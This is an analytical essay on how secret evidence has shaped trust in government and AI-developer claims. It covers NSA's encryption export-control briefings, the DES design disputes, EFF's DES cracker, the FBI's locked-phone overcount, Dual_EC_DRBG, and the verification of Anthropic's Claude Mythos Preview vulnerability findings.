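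A week later the Intelligence Committee went further. Its version would have banned the sale, even inside the United States, of encryption that did not give authorised officials an immediate way to decrypt messages. Freeh had publicly asked for something similar on 3 September.

It is uncertain how far the briefings caused these votes. Best reports that the votes came after the briefings, but the order alone does not prove a causal link. Members already interested in defence may also be more likely to join a defence committee. The House National Security Committee had a strong objection that did not depend on secret evidence. Under the original bill, a company could have forced the government to approve the export of a supercomputer by first loading commercially available encryption software onto it. The committee called this one of the bill's most serious flaws. In June the House had voted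 332 to 88 for an amendment to stop supercomputers reaching questionable foreign buyers, so many members would have opposed that part of the bill without hearing from NSA.

The full House never voted on the SAFE Act because the Rules Committee, which decides whether and in what form a bill reaches the floor, took no action. Delay helped supporters of the controls, since the existing rules stayed in force unless Congress changed them. An IBM spokesman, whom Best quotes, thought each side had enough votes to cancel out the other. The briefings therefore only had to keep the support of committees that could rewrite the bill and prevent agreement on a single version, rather than win over a majority of the House.

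### What NSA said in public

NSA presented much of its reasoning openly. In *Testimony House Committee on the Judiciary Hearing on H R 3011*, Crowell (1996) argued that encryption was widely available but not widely used because people lacked a trusted system for exchanging keys and checking whom they belonged to. He wanted any such system to include spare keys for authorised officials. He also rejected the suggestion that the government could simply build faster computers, since trying every possible key to one message in PGP, a free encryption program, would take more than six million times the age of the universe. He said that the administration's plan would affect NSA significantly, but did not say how.

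In 1997 NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, was a little more specific. He said that the United States obtained a substantial amount of significant intelligence from unencrypted sources, and that this information would probably become encrypted if the government relaxed the controls. So at least part of the intelligence that NSA expected to lose came from unencrypted messages rather than from breaking codes.

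McNamara developed this argument before the House Armed Services Committee in 1999. She expected encryption to spread to adversaries who had always communicated without it. She conceded that export controls could not stop a determined adversary from getting strong encryption, but said NSA could work on such cases one at a time as long as not everybody used encryption. Licensing also showed the agency what companies were exporting, to whom and for what purpose. If an adversary later obtained an approved product, NSA would already know how it worked. She said the remaining restrictions were aimed mostly at foreign militaries and governments.

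She could not fully describe the harm at an open hearing, and offered a classified one. Hamre similarly said that difficulty in getting the enemy's communications had significantly affected American forces in the air campaign over Kosovo, which had just ended, but that he could not elaborate. Spence and McNamara both cited a success that was no longer secret, the breaking of German and Japanese codes in the Second World War. But that example was more than 50 years old and could not show how much intelligence NSA would lose in 1999.

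NSA had a good reason not to give recent examples, since an army that learned the agency was listening to its unencrypted radio network could have started encrypting its messages within weeks. Confirming some guesses and refusing to discuss others would also have been risky, because targets could have drawn conclusions from which guesses the agency refused to discuss.

This reasoning is weaker for aggregate figures. Freeh told the committee that judges had approved 1,329 wiretaps in 1998, and that the share of the FBI's computer cases with troublesome encryption or passwords had risen from 2 to 20 per cent in four years. He also acknowledged that encryption was not yet disabling law enforcement. McNamara offered no comparable figure, such as the share of NSA's intelligence reports that relied on unencrypted messages. A single rounded figure would have given legislators some idea of what was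 at stake. NSA could have objected that foreign governments would learn from a yearly figure how well their precautions were working, but they would have learned far less from a single rounded one.

### How opponents answered

An appeal to secret evidence amounts to saying "if you knew what we know, you would agree". Opponents could not dispute evidence they had not seen, so they concentrated on whether the controls could work. Robert Andrews, who thought H.R. 850 went too far, called the availability of foreign products the key factual question. If foreign companies were already selling equally good encryption, the controls would cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anybody.

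Adam Smith, who had cast the only vote against the 1997 amendment, cited a new count of 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them using strong encryption. McNamara could not say whether the numbers were right. NSA had spent a year studying the market itself in 1996 and classified the results. It had not repeated the study, and she said any answer from the agency would have to be classified.

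Smith's count did not show how many people used the products or how good they were. Hamre noted in written answers that some products on such lists were not for sale and that others were weaker than advertised. NSA had reason to hide which products had flaws, because disclosure might have led their makers to fix them, but it had much less reason to hide how many sound products it had found. Officials also pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 33 countries coordinated their export controls, but Smith replied that it was not binding.

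Another reply accepted the secret claim but disputed what followed from it. Hamre said without qualification that Osama bin Laden was using encrypted technology. Smith agreed that this was dangerous, but observed that bin Laden had obtained the technology while the controls were in force. McNamara compared the controls to a speed limit near a school, which nobody would raise just because some drivers break it. Smith answered that such a limit does no harm, whereas export controls could make American companies lose the market lead that the NSA wanted them to keep. Evidence that bin Laden was more dangerous than the public knew would not have answered Smith's point. McNamara needed evidence that the controls kept encryption from other adversaries, and some of that evidence may have been in the classified material.

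Patrick Kennedy knew some of what the officials knew from closed briefings, which he said had helped him appreciate how hard the agencies' work was. But briefings on secret programmes had also shown him how quickly new technology reached the commercial market, and he wanted the government to work with American companies while they still led it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 850* (1999) lists him and another committee member, James Talent, among its sponsors. Kennedy's disagreement damages the appeal to secret evidence more than an outsider's would. So does the view of the National Research Council's cleared members that the public could debate the policy without such evidence.

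### H.R. 850 and the relaxation of the rules

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that H.R. 850 gained 257 co-sponsors, including a majority of both parties' leaders. The committees divided as they had in 1997. Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations kept the bill's relaxation of export controls, though each added provisions of its own. Armed Services and Intelligence wrote versions that gave the President more power to restrict exports, and Armed Services renamed its version the Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act.

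| Year and bill | House committees that approved a relaxation | House committees that reversed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, Cantwell proposal | Foreign Affairs | Intelligence (unanimous) | No relaxation passed |
| 1997, H.R. 695 | Judiciary, International Relations, Commerce | National Security (45 to 1), Intelligence | No vote by the full House |
| 1999, H.R. 850 | Judiciary, International Relations, Commerce | Armed Services, Intelligence | No vote by the full House |

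Gregson wrote in *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House* that the House might vote on H.R. 850 in September. That month the administration announced it would relax the controls itself. Officials had signalled the change in July, while they were still opposing the bill. Hamre, who said he was trying to keep a rising tide from becoming a tidal wave, promised further relaxation within weeks, and the Commerce Department's witness said a policy review would soon lead to an announcement. The officials objected to removing the controls by statute and all at once.

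The rules of January 2000 removed most of the restriction and ended NSA's broad control over the market, but the government kept a technical review of each product, reports on where exporters sent it, and licences for sales to foreign governments. NSA thus kept several powers that closely match what McNamara had defended in public: a chance to inspect products, knowledge of who was buying them, and limits on foreign governments and their militaries. In July 2000 the administration also allowed exports of encryption of any strength to the governments of the European Union and eight other countries.

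### Whether secrecy weakened support for the controls

If secrecy reduced support for the controls, opposition should have grown mainly among people who had not seen the evidence. The votes and co-sponsor counts are broadly consistent with this. The defence and intelligence committees backed the controls in 1997 and again in 1999, while the number of co-sponsors of bills to relax them rose from four in early 1994 to over 245 in 1997–98 and 257 in 1999–2000. The 1994 figure exaggerates the growth, because EFF counted co-sponsors less than three months after Cantwell introduced her bill. Most of the increase also came before the SAFE Act reached the National Security Committee.

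The NSA kept its evidence secret throughout, so secrecy alone cannot explain why support for the controls fell when it did. Secrecy could have worn down legislators' patience, but they did not say so at the July 1999 hearings. Smith and Kennedy objected that the controls hurt American companies and were futile because foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Smith said he completely shared the national security concerns. Hamre told Kennedy that the administration had lost Congress's trust, but the distrust he described concerned whether officials would change the rules fast enough and still protect security. Voters Telecomm Watch's remark about public hearings suggests that campaigners cared more about openness than legislators did.

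Briefings may also have persuaded individual members to side with the agencies. Alcee Hastings of Florida withdrew as a sponsor of H.R. 850 on 10 June 1999, the day after the Intelligence Committee held a hearing on it. The bill does not record his reason, and another sponsor had withdrawn in April, before the committee held any hearings on the bill.

Other causes explain the timing of the relaxation better. Surveys found 656 foreign encryption products in 1997 and more than 800 in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service, one American company had a Swiss firm write a version of PGP from a printed book, which the company could legally export. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition to lobby against the controls. Online shopping gave ordinary businesses a reason to want strong encryption,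 and one research institute estimated in 1998 that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. EFF broke a 56-bit key in July 1998, which made the encryption that companies could easily export look inadequate, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. The dates alone don't establish how much each cause contributed, but foreign supply and online commerce were probably the most important, because even officials who defended the controls accepted them as reasons to loosen the rules. They also strengthened the lobbying, since foreign products gave the lobbyists their best argument and online commerce gave them more allies.

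The public documents also do not show whether openness would have helped NSA. More evidence might have persuaded some of the co-sponsors, or it might have shown them that the expected loss was smaller than they had feared. The documents do not show what the agency told the committees in private, either. The members who voted 45 to 1 may have seen compelling evidence, or they may have heard much the same argument NSA was making in public, with a few classified examples added.

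## What later checks showed about secret claims on encryption

Outsiders could not check what NSA told Congress in closed briefings. Some other claims about encryption were tested when researchers rediscovered a secret technique, campaigners built a machine, the FBI rechecked its own figures and a former contractor leaked documents. The results did not always support the critics.

### The unexplained tables in DES

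The government published the whole DES algorithm, but IBM and NSA withheld the reasons for its design. NSA certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the design had no statistical or mathematical weakness. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the entries in these tables. Participants at a government workshop in September 1977 considered the algorithm sound but complained that they could not assess it completely. IBM replied that NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information from the tests. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let NSA read messages without the key.

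In the first check, Senate staff interviewed government, company and academic experts and read more than 200 pages of documents. Their public summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978), concluded that NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the standard's S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so anyone who doubted NSA had to rely on the committee's account.

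A better check came from outside the government. From 1988 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir studied a method called differential cryptanalysis, and they and others began publishing on it in 1990. In this method, an attacker has the target's machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Within each round, the machine combines both messages with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares what enters the S-boxes. The attacker can then predict how the difference will probably change from round to round. If the final texts differ as predicted, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

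The method works best when the tables are uneven. For any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible differences between the outputs. If the results were evenly spread, each output difference would occur for two pairs. In one example from DES, a single output difference occurs for eight pairs, which makes it a better guess for the attacker.

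Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's designers had known this method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. One rule was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so a bet on one table succeeds at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced the difference to spread, so the attacker must win at least 1.6 bets per round on average, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that matter in the best version of the attack. If the bets are independent, the chance of winning them all is at most about one in 275 billion. Biham and Shamir estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted on the target's own machine.

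The reason for secrecy was therefore genuine. After discussions with NSA, the designers kept their rules secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith had helped design DES and was defending his own work, but readers could test his rules against the published tables, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules that way. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) likewise concluded that some of NSA's suggested changes appeared to have strengthened DES against this attack. This evidence could not prove that DES had no other hidden flaw, but it provided an innocent explanation for the tables.

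Coppersmith's article came too late to help NSA much. It appeared in May 1994, 17 years after the government adopted DES and about four years after the method had become public and the original reason for secrecy had weakened. By then, NSA was asking the public to trust the Clipper chip, which used a classified algorithm.

### The shortened key

The critics were right in their second complaint, which was about the length of the key. The National Research Council concluded that the cut to 56 bits had clearly weakened DES considerably, other things being equal. According to the Senate summary, NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", and IBM agreed that 56 bits were more than adequate for commercial use. An internal NSA history, as quoted in an encyclopedia article distributed by the offline educational library SolarSPELL, suggests harder bargaining. It describes NSA trying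 to get the key reduced from 64 bits to 48 before the two sides compromised on 56. It also reports that NSA helped to strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the keys. An agency with unusually powerful computers could have wanted this combination of a shorter key and greater resistance to other attacks.

Outsiders could assess this weakness without NSA's secrets by counting the keys and estimating the price of the hardware. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. The Senate committee reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted considered DES adequate for at least five to ten years.

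That forecast was correct, since nobody publicly broke a DES message by trying keys until 1997. But it covered only the period to about 1988, and the government recertified the standard that year and again in 1993. The critics' concern about falling hardware costs mattered much more for a standard that stayed in use for over 20 years.

### The 1998 DES-cracking machine

In the late 1990s, officials argued that law enforcement needed access to spare keys because trying every key took too long. In March 1997, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a House subcommittee that, by an NSA estimate, a $30 million supercomputer would need an average of one year and 87 days to decrypt one message protected by 56-bit DES (Litt 1997, *Prepared Statement of Robert S. Litt*). A year later, he told senators that decrypting one such message had taken 14,000 computers over four months (Litt 1998, *Testimony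 of Robert S. Litt*).

The officials did not disclose what NSA could do with its own equipment. In June 1997, NSA's Crowell testified in a closed session of the House International Relations Committee, which later provided a censored transcript. EFF's *Overview*, a chapter of its book on the project, includes extracts in which Crowell says that law enforcement had no brute-force solution. The censor blacked out the words that follow, so readers cannot tell whether they qualified the claim.

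The uncensored part contains a mistake that an outside engineer might have caught. Crowell said that 78,000 computers had recently taken 96 days to break a 56-bit message, and that the same effort would take 7,000 years against a 64-bit key. Eight extra bits multiply the number of keys by 256, which turns 96 days into about 67 years. Later in the hearing, the FBI's director asked about a single $3 million Cray computer, and Crowell again answered "7,000 years," the same figure he had given for 78,000 ordinary machines.

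The testimony did not persuade the committee. CCIA's *'SAFE' Encryption Bill Wins Approval of House International Relations Committee* (1997), a trade association's press release, reports that a month later members voted unanimously for the bill to relax export controls and rejected an amendment that would have weakened it. EFF's book claims instead that the committee gutted the bill after hearing the officials, so the critics' accounts need checking too.

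EFF checked the official figures by building a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to about 1,500 custom chips. Each chip contained many small circuits that tried a key, tested whether the decrypted text looked meaningful, and moved on to the next key if it did not. In July 1998, EFF announced that the machine had cost less than $250,000, had taken less than a year to build, and had won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. The result was somewhat lucky, because the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, put the average time to find a key at 4.5 days and the machine's cost at $220,000.

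| Estimate or result | Equipment | Time for one 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Standards, 1976 | Its existing computers | 17,000 years |
| Most workshop participants, 1976 | Special machine, $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years for all keys |
| Published design by Michael Wiener, 1993 | Special machine, about $1 million | 3.5 hours on average |
| NSA estimate given by Litt, 1997 | Supercomputer, $30 million | 1 year and 87 days on average |
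| Public contest described by Crowell, 1997 | 78,000 computers | 96 days |
| EFF machine, 1998 | Special machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours; about 4.5 days on average |

EFF's machine was about 100 times faster than the computer in NSA's estimate and cost less than a hundredth as much. Even so, EFF conceded that some of the testimony "may have been literally true". The officials had described general-purpose computers and left out custom chips, which run DES much faster. They had little excuse for the omission, because Wiener had published a detailed design for such a chip in 1993.

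The officials' conclusion was stronger than their evidence, and they could have supported it with realistic figures. Litt pointed out that court-approved surveillance produced over two million intercepted communications in 1995, each of which would need separate decryption. A machine that takes 4.5 days per key can decrypt about 80 messages a year, so two million messages would need about 25,000 machines, costing more than $5 billion. EFF showed that a determined organisation could read one important DES message, but not that police could manage without another means of access, and its machine was useless against 128-bit keys.

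It is uncertain why officials did not. EFF argued that they were either lying or incompetent, and suggested a motive. Since the end of 1996, companies had been able to export DES if they promised to add access to spare keys within two years. That offer was attractive only as long as customers thought DES was secure. But officials may have been thinking only of the computers police could buy, or protecting NSA's capabilities.

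Cryptographers already knew that a machine could crack DES. Dr. Dobb's wrote that the real news was how long the government had denied it. EFF had built the machine mainly to convince everyone else, because members of Congress had accepted official assurances despite published designs. EFF's *Cracking DES* records that six months later, with help from nearly 100,000 personal computers, the machine found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

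### The FBI's count of locked phones

Two decades later the FBI wanted phone makers to guarantee investigators a way into encrypted devices, which would have limited the encryption the companies could sell. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said that in the previous fiscal year the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search. Each was tied to a specific subject, defendant, victim and threat, he said, according to ABA Journal. New America's *FBI Admits its Claims of “Going Dark” Were Overblown* (2018) reports that the FBI also used the figure in sworn testimony to Congress and in statements to a National Academy of Sciences committee on encryption.

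The FBI gave the total but not the records behind it, so outsiders could not recount the phones. But they had a reason to doubt the total, because the FBI had counted only 880 such devices in 2016, according to Criminal Legal News. It also reports that EFF had called the increase unexplainable.

The FBI discovered the error itself. Meyer (2018) reported in Fortune that the bureau had known about it for a month when The Washington Post broke the story on 22 May. Officials then told reporters that a programming error had caused "significant over-counting" from three databases, according to Associated Press' *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018). The Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000, and an internal estimate was about 1,200. Counting each phone once in every database would at most have tripled the total, so duplicate counting cannot fully explain the error.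 If the 1,200 estimate and the 2016 count were both accurate, the number of locked phones had grown by about a third in a year, rather than almost ninefold.

In response to the mistake, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, wrote that people could not really trust the FBI on encryption policy, and campaign groups asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate. These groups already opposed the FBI's proposal, so their statements are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. They could also cite the inspector general's March 2018 finding that the FBI's phone-breaking unit sought outside help with a mass shooter's iPhone only the day before the government went to court in 2016 to demand Apple's assistance. EFF argued that this report had also damaged the bureau's credibility.

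FBI officials replied that encryption was still a problem whatever the number. That was reasonable, since even 1,200 unreadable phones could affect many investigations, but the FBI weakened its argument by not publishing a corrected figure. On 29 May 2018 it promised a new count, but Techdirt's *FBI Back To Complaining About Encryption* (2024) found that it had not provided one 2,246 days later.

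### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption programs need unpredictable keys, which they make with a random-number generator. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, recommended four generators. NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which calculates its output from two fixed points on a mathematical curve. The standard included the points but no explanation of how NSA had chosen them.

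In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that linked them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict everything the generator would produce next, including future keys. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of having kept such a number. Outsiders could not check whether anyone had, because no known method came close to calculating it from the points alone.

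Classified documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, changed most people's minds. That September, The New York Times reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had deliberately built in the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator within days and removed it from its draft recommendations in 2014. Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents and the suspicious design.

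NSA's silence about the two points looked to outsiders much like its silence about the DES tables, but this time it apparently concealed a weakness. The episode also damaged the credibility of NIST, which had issued NSA's work under its own name. In 2014 a group of outside advisers told NIST to develop enough expertise to assess NSA's advice itself and reject it when necessary.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

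The NSA published the full algorithms for two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, the same month as the first Snowden stories. It had designed them for small devices with little computing power and wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. It claimed that the ciphers were efficient and secure, but at first it said little about why it had chosen these designs or how it had tried to break them.

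ISO's delegates, who included academic cryptographers from countries allied to the United States, asked for a fuller explanation. In 2017 NSA published notes on the design and withdrew the versions with the weakest security. Several delegations still found the explanation inadequate, and some openly cited Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2018 the delegates refused to add the ciphers to ISO's standard for lightweight encryption. Later that year, a different ISO committee accepted both for use in radio identification tags.

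Researchers have found no practical attack on the full versions of either cipher. The refusal therefore did not depend on a known flaw, and NSA may have been telling the truth. The delegates also gave up fairly little by refusing, because ISO had already approved other ciphers for small devices. They might have accepted more risk if no alternative had existed.

### Why exposure costs more than vindication restores

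One exposed falsehood weakens an agency's later assurances, including the true ones, just as a record of false alarms weakens its next warning. The delegates who discussed Simon and Speck could not tell whether NSA had hidden anything in the ciphers, but they knew it had apparently done so in an earlier standard.

In principle, a vindication should have the opposite effect. Coppersmith's disclosure showed that NSA could have a good reason for silence, and that an unexplained design could be stronger than its critics thought. A delegate who remembered both cases knew that NSA's silence had concealed a strength in one and apparently a weakness in the other. The delegate could not tell from silence alone which kind of design Simon and Speck were, and so could reasonably demand an explanation without believing that the ciphers were weak.

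The delay also reduced what NSA gained from being right. By 1994 companies had long since decided whether to use DES, and the public argument had moved on to spare keys and export limits. The people who had suspected a trapdoor in 1977 had gone 17 years without any public explanation of the tables, long enough for suspicion of NSA to become a habit.

An agency's public record may look worse than its real one. An agency with a good reason for secrecy often cannot prove it was right until the secret is no longer useful, as with the attack that IBM's designers knew about. Outsiders may expose an exaggerated figure sooner, by noticing an odd increase or building a machine that beats the estimate. But some false claims are probably never exposed, which makes the record look better, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

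An agency can limit the loss of credibility by correcting its own errors quickly and completely. The FBI discovered the over-counting in April 2018, before any outsider did, but the public learned of it from a newspaper. If the FBI had announced the mistake when it found it and published a new total with an explanation of the method, it would have shown that its internal checks worked.

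## Unpublished findings by AI developers

The public waited 17 years for IBM to explain the tables in the Data Encryption Standard. After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims within weeks, because software makers were fixing the flaws the model had found and a British government institute was testing the model. Outsiders still have to take many of the other claims on trust.

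### From a test result to a restriction

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a published policy called the Preparedness Framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release in the usual way. It tests the model, compares the results with the policy's thresholds, and decides which safeguards or limits on access the model needs. At release it publishes a system card reporting the tests and safeguards. OpenAI calls its top threshold for hacking "Critical". The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

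Outsiders can read OpenAI's threshold but cannot easily apply it, because the wording does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong a target's defences must be to count as hardened. OpenAI's staff and the experts they consult judge this in private, so even a reader who knew every test score might not be able to predict whether they would find the threshold met.

The scores depend on choices the developer makes before testing, such as how long the model may work, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British AI Security Institute, describes a set of hacking tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. This limit lets the institute compare models over time, but it also understates what they can do. The institute allows 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and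 expects that recent models would do better still with more. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low score by setting a low token limit, or a high score by choosing undefended targets.

It also matters which version of a model was tested. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had reached the market without a wave of attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of this confusion to test results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

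In a system card, the developer states its conclusion and usually gives some scores, but leaves out hazardous detail such as working attack code. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined scores from about 15 hacking tests into one index. Many of the scores came from system cards, including some from simulated attacks that OpenAI had built for its own use. Readers can use the scores from those simulations to compare OpenAI's models with each other, but cannot rerun the simulations or check how realistic they are.

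### What Anthropic claimed and showed

Anthropic published its main technical account of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They said they put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and then asked another copy whether each reported flaw was real and important.

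Some of the evidence compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When given flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs, while the older models took complete control of none.

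Other evidence consisted of repaired flaws that any specialist could examine. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD received a message about which data had arrived, it checked the end of the reported range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the program treated the same number as both too low and too high. It then deleted a record it still needed, and the machine crashed. A thousand runs of the search on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings. Carlini and colleagues also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but conceded that it would be hard to exploit.

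These examples showed that the model could find subtle flaws, but not that it had found thousands of serious ones. Readers had to rely for that claim mainly on 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this rate held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its claims were hard to verify because it was withholding the details of unrepaired flaws, which were over 99 per cent of the total.

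Anthropic limited access to the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. This kept the model from attackers but also prevented most independent researchers from repeating the experiments. The NSA's critics had faced a similar problem, but they could build their own machine to test what officials said about DES.

### Later counts of reported and repaired flaws

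Anthropic has since published running totals. The May figures come from its first progress report and from its public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models. A project's maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after its code.

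| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Repaired after a report | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. However, fewer than 2 per cent of all the possible flaws had been repaired by November, not much more than in April. Some of the remainder are false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing.

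The delay comes mostly from human work, since people must reproduce each flaw, write a report, and design and test a repair. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down. The delay affects how long the evidence stays secret, because Anthropic promised in April to reveal the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it. By November it had reported only about 13 per cent of the possible flaws, so most of them had no deadline for disclosure.

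### False alarms and severity

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had complained that the published evidence omitted the rate of false alarms. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on his website, likened that evidence to a "highlight reel". Anthropic addressed much of this complaint in its May report. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had carefully checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6 per cent were real flaws. By November, outside firms had checked 6,376 findings of all kinds and confirmed 94.2 per cent.

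The suspicion that the figure missing in April was unflattering now looks mistaken, though it was reasonable at the time. Anthropic may not have checked enough reports by then to give a reliable figure. The later figures don't show what share of all the model's findings are real. Anthropic hired the firms that checked the findings and sent them the most serious-looking ones first, so the roughly 31,000 unchecked findings could contain a higher share of false alarms. Anthropic also counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it.

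The severity ratings proved less reliable. Of the 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, only 62.4 per cent were both real and that serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Even with the lower rate in its own May report, Anthropic estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. That estimate is still consistent with the claim of thousands, although the close agreement on severity in the first 198 reports did not persist.

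Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic later corrected a different set of figures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many of the reported flaws were duplicates. Anthropic published the corrected totals, which the FBI did not do for its count of locked phones.

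### The boy who cried wolf

David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf. The comparison implies that AI developers have given false warnings before, and critics often cite GPT-2, a text-generating model. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI at the time.

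Little harm followed even the full release of GPT-2, which is a fair reason to discount a developer's unsupported warning. The 2019 warning was a prediction about what people would do with a text generator, whereas much of what Anthropic claimed in 2026 concerned existing flaws in other people's software, whose makers could confirm or reject each report. A poor record is a reason to doubt claims that nobody else can check, but it matters much less for a flaw that Mozilla has found in its own code and repaired.

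Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was a partner of Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to have its engineers work on imaginary flaws. Its account was less dramatic than some of the news coverage. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers but did not find that it had uncovered new kinds of flaw.

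In the first weeks, outsiders could trace few repairs to Project Glasswing, the scheme through which partners got access. VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to the project. By November, Anthropic counted 230 catalogue entries for flaws its models had found.

### Whether cheaper models found the same flaws

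In June 2026 Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The best-known evidence for this view comes from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight other models tested detected Anthropic's showcase flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. A small free model also worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

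AISLE had given these models the relevant piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole projects. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. A score of eight out of eight also means little unless the same models do not flag safe code, since a model that flagged everything would get the same score. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* cites independent researchers who found this problem in similar models, which detected nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible flaws in repaired code.

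AISLE answered the first objection with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*, in which a simple program scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. With small models, the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, and it also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar later tried the program on about 50 files with two free models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run complicated that result.

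Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most carefully examined programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find.

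The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations also rose after the launch, and in May it was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. Epoch AI points out that spending could explain much of this increase. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

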